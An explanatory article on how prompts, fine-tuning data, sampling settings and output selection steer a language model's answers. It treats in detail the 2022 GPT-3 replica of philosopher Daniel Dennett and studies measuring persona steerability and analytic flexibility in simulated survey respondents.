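# Steering a language model's output through prompts and fine-tuning data, and doing so when the model imitates a real person

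## How prompts and training data change what a model says

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, after which it can answer questions, hold a conversation or write in a particular author's style. Steering means changing a model's inputs or training data, or selecting among its outputs, to get the kind of answers someone wants. Most steering is mundane. A company may want its support assistant to stay polite, or a teacher may want simpler explanations. Steering is more delicate when the model answers in the name of a real person, because readers may take the steered answer for that person's view.

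### From text to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model calculates a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that after the words "John took his hat and", GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave "left" a probability of 31%, "went" 19%, "coat" 13% and "put" 12%. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

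The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication, a step that *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. Let x be the prompt, meaning all the text the model receives before it answers. Let θ be the weights, the numbers inside the model (often billions of them) that training adjusts. For an answer y made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

p(y | x, θ) = p(y₁ | x, θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, θ)

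where the vertical bar reads "given". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small push at the start can carry a long way. An answer that opens with "Yes" will usually go on to defend yes.

The left-hand side is conditioned only on the prompt x and the weights θ. Anyone who wants different answers can therefore change the prompt, change the weights, or leave both alone and choose among the answers the model produces. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods in IBM's steering software in much the same way, with a further category for methods that edit a model's internal activity while it runs.

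### Changing the prompt

The prompt usually has at least two parts, a system prompt followed by the user's message. The system prompt holds standing instructions from the operator, the person or organisation that runs the model for others. In many products the user never sees it. Developers often use it to assign the model a role, which Anthropic's *System prompts* recommends as its most powerful use.

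A few words in the system prompt can reverse a model's answer. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, whether it often starts arguments with people. With no system prompt, it replied that it was a digital assistant and had no personal interactions. When the system prompt listed the principle "It makes me feel good to help other people", it answered that it tries to avoid conflict. When the principle was about ignoring other people's needs, it answered that it loves "to stir the pot".

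Other text in a prompt can steer the output in the same way as instructions. Google's glossary of generative AI describes a prompt that asks for a country's official currency and ends with "India:". The model might reply "rupee", "INR" or "₹". If the prompt first lists "France: EUR" and "United Kingdom: GBP", "INR" becomes the natural continuation, although no instruction mentions codes. The wording of the question is also part of x, so a user who asks a leading question is steering the model too, perhaps without noticing.

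Retrieval is a more automatic way to change the prompt. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Developers use retrieval partly because a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is limited. Whoever chooses the documents and sets the search rule decides which evidence the model receives for each question.

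### Changing the weights

The first round of training, pretraining, sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set. In the common form that OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes, a developer supplies example prompts together with the answers the model ought to give. Ten examples are the minimum, and OpenAI sees improvements from 50 to 100. For each prompt xᵢ and answer yᵢ, training nudges the weights so that p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) rises. In formal terms it lowers the loss

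L(θ) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

and ends with new weights θ′. These apply to every later prompt, including prompts unlike any in the training set. A reader who inspects only the prompt will find no trace of the change.

An epoch is one full pass through the fine-tuning data. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* advises one or two more epochs if the model follows the data too little, and one or two fewer if its answers become less varied than expected. With too many epochs, a model can overfit, meaning that it memorises its examples instead of learning anything general from them. The mix of examples also matters. If 60% of the training answers are refusals but only 5% of real questions call for one, the fine-tuned model will refuse far too often. Including too much of one kind of text can cause this sort of skew even when every example is accurate.

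Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, or to a company that will adjust them on request. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. New customers can no longer use it, and OpenAI will restrict self-serve creation of fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Anyone with suitable hardware can still fine-tune models with downloadable weights.

### Choosing among answers

Software samples tokens according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Among just the four GPT-3 continuations above, "Left" has a 41% share at temperature 1 and a 59% share at temperature 0.5, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it. Some models no longer offer the setting. It has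 no effect on Claude 5 Sonnet, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, which is for developers who use the model through OpenRouter.

Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a user can also steer its output by cherry-picking, which means generating several answers and showing only the ones that suit them. If a model gives the wanted answer with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An answer that turns up one time in ten has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten tries and an 88% chance in twenty. The model did produce the answer shown, and there may be nothing wrong with its prompt or weights, so readers would have to see the discarded answers to know how unusual it was.

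### A worked example in log-odds

Log-odds are a better scale than percentages for comparing the effects of prompts and training data, because a probability cannot go above 100%, while log-odds have no upper limit. If p is the probability of a yes, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that is equally likely to answer yes or no has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0.

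In an example with invented numbers, a leading prompt adds 1.1 to the log-odds of yes, which multiplies the odds by about three. Fine-tuning on one-sided texts adds another 1.1.

| Set-up | Log-odds | Odds of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, original weights | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Leading prompt only | 1.1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Leading prompt and fine-tuning | 2.2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

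The second push is as strong as the first but moves the probability by 15 points instead of 25. The change is even smaller near 0% or 100%. For example, the same leading prompt would raise the probability of an answer from 1% to only about 3%. So a prompt that has little effect on a question where the model is nearly certain may still have a large effect on one where it is uncertain.

Real effects may not add up so neatly, though there is good evidence that they do in one case. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) put up to 128 examples of a persona's yes/no answers into the prompt and also edited the model's internal activity. A formula that added the two effects in log-odds closely predicted the behaviour of small models, with a correlation of 0.98 on data held back from the fitting. The experiment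 did not involve fine-tuning.

The results are less clear when prompts and fine-tuning are combined. *Bridging the Plausibility-Validity Gap by Fine-Tuning a Reasoning-Enhanced LLM for Chemical Synthesis* (2025) reports that, in a chemistry task, fine-tuning raised the rate of chemically valid output from 15.7% to 72.1% with a basic prompt and from 50.3% to 97.4% with a better one. Fine-tuning had a smaller effect with the better prompt in percentage points (47 against 56) but a larger one in log-odds (about 3.6 against 2.6), so the two effects do not simply add on either scale.

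Fine-tuning can also weaken the prompt's influence. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) gave models the same search-relevance task in several paraphrases and measured how much their performance varied. Fine-tuning cut that variation by 54–71% in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, but a model with 8 billion showed no clear change. A prompt's effect measured on an original model may therefore differ after fine-tuning.

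### Ways to build a replica

A replica is a language model set up to answer as one particular person. Researchers also use the terms digital twin, digital doppelgänger and mimetic model. The last comes from *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022), which defines it as an algorithm trained on data from a specific individual to predict and simulate that individual's behaviour in new situations. Its examples include chess engines that play like a given human player. The paper calls the imitated person the target, and uses fidelity to mean how accurately the model matches the target's behaviour. It also distinguishes the creator, who builds the model, from the operator, who uses it, though one party often does both. A replica can respond to questions that nobody put to the target, whereas a deepfake video typically presents a fixed, precomputed performance.

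The easiest method is to describe the person in the system prompt. A famous author's name may be nearly enough, since pretraining will have included text by and about that author. For a private person, the model fills gaps in the description with whatever is typical of people who fit it.

Adding the person's own words to the prompt narrows those gaps. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compares two sets of replicas built on a Google Gemini model. One set received only the participants' demographic details, while the other also received each participant's interview transcript and answers to personality-type questionnaires. Both sets received this information only through the prompt.

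Retrieval becomes useful when a person's corpus, the texts from which the creator builds the replica, outgrows the context window. The stored material can also be synthetic. *MemoryForge* (2026) presents a system that generates a lifetime of autobiographical memories from a brief description of a persona, then retrieves from those memories.

Fine-tuning a model on a person's words changes its weights so that it imitates that person, as in the GPT-3 model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Fine-tuning costs more than prompting and is inconvenient if the creator wants to revise the persona often.

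Creators can combine fine-tuning and retrieval, which seem to contribute different things. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages, 72,652 in all. The researchers fine-tuned an open model for two epochs, and in other versions retrieved up to five relevant memories for each question. Seven of the volunteer's acquaintances ranked the answers. Fine-tuning helped mainly with everyday chat, where tone and brevity count, and retrieval helped more with opinions and preferences. When asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply in the volunteer's style, while the retrieval version named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like an individual.

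This result comes from a single volunteer, and the split may be less clean for other people. If it holds, an operator could keep a convincing fine-tuned voice and change its opinions by swapping the passages that supply them.

### Faithful and directed steering

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the real person would give answer y to question x, and let r(y | x) be the probability with which someone else would like the person to be heard giving that answer. In faithful steering, the operator tries to bring the replica's answers closer to q, while in directed steering the operator tries to bring them closer to r. The distinction is in the operator's aim, so a faithful attempt can still result in poor fidelity, and a directed one can match the person's real view by luck.

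People can also use directed steering on replicas of themselves, even for minor changes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine someone who has a replica answer their e-mail and covertly sets it to be more polite than they are. The researchers ask whether this is deceptive, and whether it is any worse than following advice on writing politer e-mails.

Steering a replica toward accuracy and steering it toward a preferred answer use the same tools. Suppose someone asks a replica of a dead company founder whether the family should sell the firm. The operator has removed all the founder's letters from before 1990 from the corpus. The operator might have done this because the founder changed her mind that year and the old letters would misrepresent her, or because the old letters oppose a sale and the operator wants a yes. The edit and the resulting replica are the same in either case.

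Leaving out old texts could also plausibly have an innocent explanation, since they can make a replica worse. When Guo and colleagues gave their best system more of the volunteer's history, its similarity to the volunteer's real messages improved up to about eight years of history and then fell slightly. It can be just as unclear whether someone is trying to improve the imitation or steer it when they tell the model to "be more decisive", train it for an extra epoch on the late speeches, or choose one answer out of ten because it "sounds most like her".

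If the founder had answered the question in her lifetime, the family could compare the replica's answer with hers. If nobody proposed the sale until after her death, they can't know how she would have answered. Even with a log of every change the operator made, people could still dispute the operator's reasons.

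## A documented case: the language model of Daniel Dennett

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher at Tufts University who wrote about consciousness, free will, evolution and religion. In 2022 Anna Strasser, Matthew Crosby and Eric Schwitzgebel fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of his published work, with his permission and help. They put the same ten questions to Dennett and to the model, then tested whether people could tell the answers apart. Crosby left after changing careers, and Schwitzgebel's son David joined. The final account is *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023).

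Few replicas have such a complete public record. The team described its training data, its prompt and its rules for discarding outputs, and Dennett was alive to answer the questions himself. This was faithful steering because the team wanted the model to match him, but someone with a preferred answer could have used almost any of these decisions to produce that answer.

### The pilot models

The team first practised on other authors, fine-tuning GPT-3 on English translations of Immanuel Kant's work and on posts from Eric Schwitzgebel's blog. Strasser wanted a living philosopher for the main project so that the team could ask him about the results, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*.

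They then built two trial models of Dennett by fine-tuning Curie, a version of GPT-3 about a tenth the size of the full Davinci model, on roughly half of his publications. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022), in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, judged the better answers nearly comparable to a first-year student's essay on Dennett's views. Curie without fine-tuning did much worse on the same prompts. This was the builders' own informal impression, but it encouraged them to train Davinci on a larger corpus.

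### Corpus and training

The final corpus contained 15 books and 269 articles, about three million tokens. Dennett had given the team a folder of scans, web pages and Word files. Team members converted these to plain text and removed headers, footers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, because they assumed that such material would make the output recognisably non-human.

With a corpus this large, leaving out one article would probably change little, but leaving out a whole category of text could matter more. For instance, philosophers often put qualifications in footnotes, so a model trained only on the main text might give slightly more confident answers than the author would. Nobody has tested whether that happened here.

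Strasser and colleagues were more concerned about Dennett's habit of describing other philosophers' positions, which the model might present as his own. A hostile editor could make this problem much worse, while using only sentences Dennett wrote, by keeping the passages where he sets out an opponent's view and cutting his replies.

Three million tokens is also very little compared with GPT-3's pretraining data, which had nearly 500 billion. The fine-tuned model therefore kept most of what it had learned from other people's writing, probably including a lot of writing about Dennett.

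The team divided the corpus into 1,828 segments, averaging about 1,600 tokens each. They left every prompt blank and used the segments as the answers, which was OpenAI's standard recommendation for open-ended text. This also meant that nobody had to write sample questions with ideal answers. Writing them would have let the team decide directly what the replica should say about each topic, but its opinions came from the books instead. In the pilot, the team had also tried using one passage as the prompt and the next as the answer, but this made no appreciable difference, so they kept the blank prompts.

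The team trained the model for four epochs, again following the standard advice, although the pilots had suggested that fewer might reduce overfitting. When the team presented early results, some listeners raised the related objection that if the model had memorised Dennett's books, experts who picked its answers were only "mistaking Dennett for Dennett", as Eric Schwitzgebel put it in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022).

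Two checks found little evidence that the model was copying its training text. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found 5% overall similarity between the model's answers and the comparison texts, and it flagged no passage as similar to the training corpus. The team also searched for identical strings of words and found five strings of seven or more words and sixteen of six words, mostly book titles and stock phrases such as "of course it begs the question". The model was therefore composing new sentences, so nobody could check an answer by looking up the passage it came from.

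### The prompt and the settings

For the test, the team used a minimal prompt consisting of the label "Interviewer", the question, and then the label "Dennett", after which the model continued the text. The prompt did not describe Dennett, list his views or instruct the model to be witty or brief.

In the pilot, the team wrote introductory texts for particular topics, using excerpts from real interviews with Dennett that were not in the training data. Strasser and colleagues called the choice of introductory text the most important factor in the quality of the output. The final test used a minimal prompt. One reason, according to *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, was that a longer prompt might have nudged the model toward particular philosophical content, and critics could then have credited the prompt with the result.

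The team gave up some answer quality to keep the experiment clean. A company selling access to a replica would have good reason to use whatever prompt gave the best answers. It would then be hard to separate helping the model sound like Dennett from influencing what it says. For example, an interview excerpt in which Dennett discusses consciousness gives the model a sample of how he talks, but it also puts one particular statement of his position directly before the question.

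Even the bare prompt was not entirely neutral, because it included the questions. The question on robot belief, for example, mentions chess-playing machines and the idea of beliefs as "convenient fictions". Both are familiar from Dennett's early work, so the wording may have drawn the model toward that period. Dennett answered identically worded questions, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

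The team used OpenAI's default settings, including a temperature of 0.7. In the pilot, lower temperatures had made the answers more repetitive. At 0.4 and 0.25, the model also seemed to give more evasive replies, such as ones opening with "There is no easy answer to this question". If that impression was right, someone who wanted a replica to avoid a subject could partly achieve this by lowering the temperature, without changing the corpus or prompt.

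### Which outputs counted

For each question, the team sampled outputs from the model until four had passed two mechanical tests. An output could be at most five words shorter than Dennett's own reply, and it could not contain the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett". The team cut each output at the first full stop after it reached the required length, and standardised the quotation marks and dashes so that punctuation would not reveal which answer was Dennett's.

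In his blog post *Results* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel writes that about a third of the outputs were discarded. Two questions were much harder, and getting four usable answers to each took 16 and 22 attempts. Those two questions alone account for 30 discarded outputs, so the overall share was probably above a third.

The main reason to trust the test is that none of these rules depended on whether an answer sounded like Dennett or agreed with him. Mechanical rules can still favour one kind of answer, though. If a model says no in five words and yes in fifty, a minimum length will remove most of the noes. Cutting an answer short can have a similar effect if it keeps an opening concession but removes the later sentence that retracts it. There is no sign that either happened here, but an operator could choose such a rule for its effect and truthfully describe it as a formatting requirement.

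The team also misapplied the rules in some cases. Three days after posting the results, Schwitzgebel reported that 3 of the 40 outputs were the wrong length, including an answer to the robot question that was too long. The errors affected the question the experts found hardest and the ones they found second and third easiest. He concluded that leaving all three out would not materially change the results.

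### Could people find the real Dennett?

Participants saw five answers to each question, one from Dennett and four from the model, and had to pick Dennett's. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

| Group | Number of people | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of Schwitzgebel's blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants with college degrees | 98 | Near 20% |

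Dennett and Strasser had nominated the experts, and the team expected them to reach at least 80%. None got all ten questions right, and only one got nine. Of the blog readers, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy. The ordinary participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They answered five questions instead of ten and knew only that the real author was a well-known philosopher. They averaged 1.2 correct, even with a one-dollar bonus for getting three.

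Suppose an expert recognises Dennett's answer with probability k and otherwise guesses blindly among the five. The expected score is then k + 0.2(1 − k), and setting this to the experts' score of 0.51 gives k ≈ 0.39. On this simple model, the experts recognised Dennett's answer about four times in ten. In practice they could often rule out one or two weak answers before guessing, so the true figure would be lower.

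The experts also rated how much each answer resembled what Dennett might say, on a scale from 1 to 5. His own answers averaged 3.5 and the model's 2.3. But each question came with four of the model's answers, and one good one was enough to draw votes away from Dennett's. One reader of the blog suggested that if an expert had first picked the best quarter of the outputs, the other experts might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their score would have dropped, but doubted it would have dropped that far.

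Dennett reached a similar verdict. He told Vice that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and that he would gladly endorse a few of the best. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was not surprised that a model trained on Dennett's writing produced text that sounded like him, but she stressed that the text meant nothing to GPT-3.

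Some participants may have found the real answers without thinking about the philosophy. One blog reader scored eight out of ten, partly by ruling out every answer that contained the phrase "I think". Another noticed that Dennett used first names for people he knew. Schwitzgebel later judged that the model had captured Dennett's content better than his style, and that its answers lacked his wit. So a correct choice does not show that the model got the opinion wrong, because the participant may have recognized the real answer from its prose alone.

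These results are for single paragraphs. Schwitzgebel had no doubt that the experts would soon have noticed the difference in a long conversation with the model. GPT-3 could handle only about 1,500 words at a time and kept no memory between exchanges. Later models can process far more text, and newer imitation tests use them, so the 51% is best read as a result about GPT-3 in 2022.

### The question about robots

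The experts did worst on a question about whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. It also asked whether there is an important difference between a chess machine, whose beliefs may be a convenient fiction, and a human being, who seems to have beliefs in some fuller sense. The five answers, in paraphrase, drew these votes:

| Answer | Author | Experts choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents; the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby | Dennett | 5 |
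| Some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, as the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT suggests | Model | 11 |
| A chess computer differs from a human, but its internal representations are as much a fiction as anything else we might invent to explain its behaviour | Model | 8 |
| A robot with beliefs would be very difficult to build but not impossible | Model | 1 |
| People should build a robot that can learn, reason and work out what it ought to do | Model | 0 |

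The experts had good reason not to choose Dennett's real answer. In the 1970s and 1980s he was known for the view that something has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally. He called this approach the intentional stance. On this view a chess machine has beliefs, because the practical way to predict its next move is to suppose that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect it. An expert who remembered Dennett's books from that period would expect him to readily accept that robots can have beliefs.

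Eric Schwitzgebel returned to the question in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025), which uses the team's nickname for the model. He writes that Dennett had grown much more sceptical about AI by the end of his career and was warning about "counterfeit people", which Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023) discusses. But these late, sceptical texts were a small part of Dennett's collected works, so a model trained on all of them would lean toward his earlier views. On this question, the model was arguably closer to the collected works than Dennett's own late views were.

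Other outputs fit this reading. Asked about free will, the model wrote that *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year, though Dennett published it in 2003. Elsewhere it mentioned "my new book" *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, which came out in 2013. The corpus contained sentences Dennett wrote at many different times, and the model did not write from one consistent date. A wrong publication date is easy to catch, but an opinion Dennett had since given up would be harder to notice because it would sound as current as one he still held.

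Still, Schwitzgebel inferred the explanation from the corpus and did not test it by training a second model on the late work alone. Three of the four machine answers clearly favour robot belief, and the other is hard to classify. If the model were equally likely to answer either way, three clear answers would all favour robot belief one time in eight, so these answers are only weak evidence that the model tends to favour it.

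It is also uncertain how far Dennett had changed his view. In July 2022 he told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, because he still regarded chess computers as very limited agents whose behaviour people can predict from the intentional stance. That sentence would have brought his answer closer to the model's. P.D. Magnus, commenting on the blog, thought that Dennett had not answered the question at all, and wondered whether he would have replied differently in an ordinary interview. Dennett knew that his words would appear beside a machine's, which may have encouraged him to be clever.

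Dennett's reply was one draw from q, the range of answers he might have given, and his later regret suggests that he might have answered differently on another day. The test counts only that reply as correct, which is reasonable for a guessing game but a weak basis for deciding that a replica has made a mistake.

The experts are also an imperfect standard. Strasser and colleagues had warned in the pilot paper that authors and experts may disagree about what an author would say. On this question, a developer who tuned a replica until experts approved would have tuned it away from Dennett's own answer.

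As with the company founder's letters, an operator could exploit differences between Dennett's earlier and later writing. An operator who wanted to use Dennett's authority to support the claim that machines have beliefs could train the model on his complete works, or give recent texts more weight to support the opposite claim. One blog reader suggested giving recent texts more weight, though not as a way to exploit Dennett's authority.

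### Fidelity against novelty

Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, argues that replicas in general face a trade-off between fidelity, meaning closeness to the original corpus, and novelty, meaning new and creative responses. Schwitzgebel credits the point to Sharma. A replica with perfect fidelity could only quote. Dennett discussed using the model to find quotations, but most users want it to combine ideas or take up subjects the author never addressed. A replica with too much novelty gives random or generic answers that no longer sound like anyone in particular.

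Sharma compares this to software that recommends restaurants. Naming only the places where a customer already eats would be accurate but useless, and picking at random would be no more helpful than a phone book. A good system suggests somewhere new that resembles the customer's favourites, and it might have a dial for how different the suggestions should be. At a cool setting, someone who likes Mexican and Indian food gets more of both. At a hotter setting, the system might suggest a Thai place that people with similar tastes rate highly.

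The customer in the analogy can find out whether the recommendation was good by eating at the Thai place. When a replica's output goes beyond its corpus, though, often only the person it imitates could judge it. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts, described a related problem to Vice. GPT-3 made things up when a question fell outside the patterns in its training data, and a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell.

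An operator therefore has more room to steer a replica's answers to new questions. A reader can check a replica's account of Dennett's view of free will against *Freedom Evolves*, but has no such source for its comments on a law passed after his death. New questions are also the ones people are most likely to want a replica to answer.

Staying close to the corpus does not guarantee that a replica reflects what the person thinks now, as the robot question shows. Schwitzgebel describes a replica as a snapshot, or an average, of someone's output over time, and an average can miss a change of mind. Aaron Zimmerman, replying to him on Facebook, suggested that Dennett had changed his view by thinking further, and that a machine would have to question itself to do the same. Schwitzgebel found this plausible. He added that a replica might develop as a person does if its speculations fed back into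 its later answers. It might also develop in a direction the person would never have taken, and there would be no corpus to compare it with.

Dennett was an unusually good subject for this study. He wrote a great deal, including on the topics in the quiz, and his views were famous enough for the team to find 25 experts on them. Most people leave far less writing, so a model imitating them would have to fill more gaps from pretraining. A study of one philosopher cannot show how much worse the imitation would be.

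### Picking the answer you want

In the quiz, the team avoided cherry-picking by taking the first four outputs that passed the mechanical tests. The pilot shows why this mattered. There the team asked the Davinci model what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, the felt, subjective side of experience. Strasser and colleagues printed four completions of the same prompt:

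- He would probably say yes, though perhaps not in the way humans have it, because consciousness comes in layers and a suitable robot might have some of them.
- He would say that it could, although he does not seem entirely comfortable with the idea.
- He would say never, because he thinks there is no such thing as phenomenology.
- He would say never, but that doesn't mean the robots in his book aren't conscious.

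Two of the answers lean yes and two lean no, although the model and the prompt were the same each time. A journalist who published only the first answer would give readers the opposite impression from one who published only the third.

If yes and no are equally likely and the draws are independent, four answers will all be yes with probability 1/16 and all be no with probability 1/16. The remaining 14/16, or 87.5%, is the chance that both appear, so an editor with four answers to choose from can usually publish either. More generally, if p is the probability of yes, the chance of seeing both kinds in n draws is

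1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of yes | 4 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| 95% | 19% | 40% | 64% |

Even if a model says yes 95% of the time, someone who generates twenty answers will probably get at least one no. Four completions are too few to estimate how often the Dennett model would say yes. An even split would be quite common if the rate were 50%, and not rare if it were 70%.

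In this case neither side would have been right. Dennett thought "phenomenal consciousness" a misleading concept, and on some common understandings of the term he denied that even humans have it. Strasser and colleagues point out that a good answer could have accepted that AI could in principle be conscious while objecting to the phrase. None of the model's four answers did that. An editor can choose only from what the model produces, so even a well-meaning one might have had to discard all four and try again.

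Cherry-picking can also be useful. The team considered looking for prompts and settings that would let users systematically select the most insightful answers, and found that playing with the model sometimes reminded them of relevant parts of Dennett's work. A scholar can harmlessly generate fifty answers and follow up the one that suggests a new connection, as long as they then consult Dennett's books. But publishing that one answer as what Dennett would say, without the other forty-nine, is misleading.

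The team advised people to label such models clearly as models, and promised to share sample outputs only with Dennett's explicit permission. He could therefore have blocked any answer he thought misrepresented him, or one that was accurate but unflattering. The quiz participants saw all forty selected answers, so there is no sign that he used this power to shape the test.

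## Experiments that change the prompt

The Dennett team kept its prompt minimal so that critics could not attribute the results to the prompt. Other researchers keep a model's weights fixed, vary the prompt or the settings, and measure how much the answers change. Most of these experiments use ordinary assistants or invented characters, but they are relevant to replicas because many replicas are ordinary models with a description of a person in the prompt.

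### Measuring steerability

Miehling and colleagues built their benchmark from short first-person statements sorted by trait and direction. For agreeableness, one side includes a statement about treating people kindly and the other a statement about enjoying arguments. They put k statements from one side into the system prompt as principles, then asked the model whether it would say other statements from both sides. They used the answers to estimate a profile, which is a distribution for the probability that the model shows the trait.

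Let P be the profile without steering and P⁺ₖ the profile after k statements in favour of the trait. Let M⁺ and M⁻ be the profiles of a model whose every answer favours or opposes it. The steerability index for the upward direction is

γ⁺ₖ = [W(P, M⁺) − W(P⁺ₖ, M⁺)] / W(M⁺, M⁻)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The top line is how much closer the prompt brought the model to the extreme. An index of 0 means no movement, and a negative one means that the prompt backfired. The downward index works the same way with M⁻ as the target.

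Suppose each profile is a single number from 0 to 1, and a model starts at 0.8 on agreeableness. An upward prompt can score at most 0.2, while a downward prompt can score up to 0.8. A prompt that triples the odds raises this model to 0.92, and one that cuts the odds to a third lowers it to 0.57. The scores are 0.12 and 0.23, although the two effects are equally strong in log-odds. So a model can look easier to steer in one direction only because of where it starts. A model can also be hard to steer in a direction where it has plenty of room to move. Miehling and colleagues found signs of both.

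The experiments covered six small models from 2024. With a single statement in the prompt, Llama 3 8B shifted by an average of 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward, and IBM's Granite 7B by only 0.05 and 0.16. Adding more statements usually shifted a model further, but the more advanced models levelled off sooner, and a few shifted back slightly as the number of statements grew.

System prompts can greatly shift the political answers of newer commercial models. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven of these models in May 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 12 political personas, each a paragraph of 70 to 250 words, and put one at a time in the system prompt. The models then answered 70 items from a political questionnaire, ten times per persona. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the most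 libertarian persona raised the average score by about 29 points, and the hardline authoritarian persona lowered it from about 56 to about 6.

The researchers attribute such asymmetries to the models' starting points. This explanation fits the economic results well. The hardline right-wing persona moved models further than the radical left-wing one (52 points against 38), but the left-wing persona brought them closer to its target because most models had started on the left. On the liberty scale, starting points explain only part of the asymmetry. The authoritarian persona moved models about 89% of the distance available, and the libertarian persona about 67%.

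The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% on questions of progress and tradition, while the choice of model explained under 3%. Bućan and colleagues say the persona figures are high partly because they wrote the personas to span the political spectrum. They contrast their result with an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that varied the questionnaire but not the persona, where the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation. Such percentages depend heavily on what the experimenter chose to vary.

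The personas also changed the models' opinions on topics the personas didn't cover. Models given economically left-wing personas tended to express progressive social views, and those given economically right-wing personas tended to express traditional ones. In pilot tests, the models drifted toward these pairings even when the prompt specified an unusual combination. An operator who built a replica of a socially conservative trade unionist by describing only her economic views might unintentionally give it social views she never held.

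Stronger wording did not always help either. Five of the seven models gave economic answers that were less left-wing under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle version of that persona.

### Trying many set-ups

Some social scientists use language models to simulate survey respondents, in what they call silicon samples. Before they have any data, they must choose a model, its settings and a prompt. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much these choices matter. His first study simulated 85 real people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans. He varied four things:

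| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Four ordinary models and five reasoning models |
| Setting | Low or high reasoning effort for four of the reasoning models; temperature 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 for the other five models |
| Personal details in the prompt | None, age and gender only, or extensive |
| Presentation | All questions at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time |

The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people. Among the simulated people, it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across 252 set-ups. The estimate closest to the real value, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, with extensive personal details and one question at a time. When only the temperature was changed, the correlation was −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5.

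Some of the error would occur with real data too, because 85 people is a small sample. When Cummins split the real participants into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulated correlations typically differed from the real ones by 0.26. But the set-ups with temperature 0 alone covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78, so random sampling of tokens is unlikely to be the main cause of the spread.

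Cummins's second study revisited an influential 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, which found that GPT-3 could reproduce the relationships between Americans' backgrounds, political attitudes and votes. Cummins used 500 respondents from the same election survey and tested 66 set-ups, which varied the model, its settings, the style of the prompt and the amount of background information in it. In the 53 set-ups with usable results, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original paper.

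Most of these choices are defensible. A researcher who hopes for a strong link between the two questionnaires could run all 252 set-ups, publish only the one that gave 0.78, and accurately describe its model, temperature and prompt. Anyone who repeated that set-up would probably get a similar answer, so repeating it probably wouldn't reveal that the researcher had selected it from many. Cherry-picking single answers is easier to catch, because asking the same question again may produce the kind of answer the researcher discarded.

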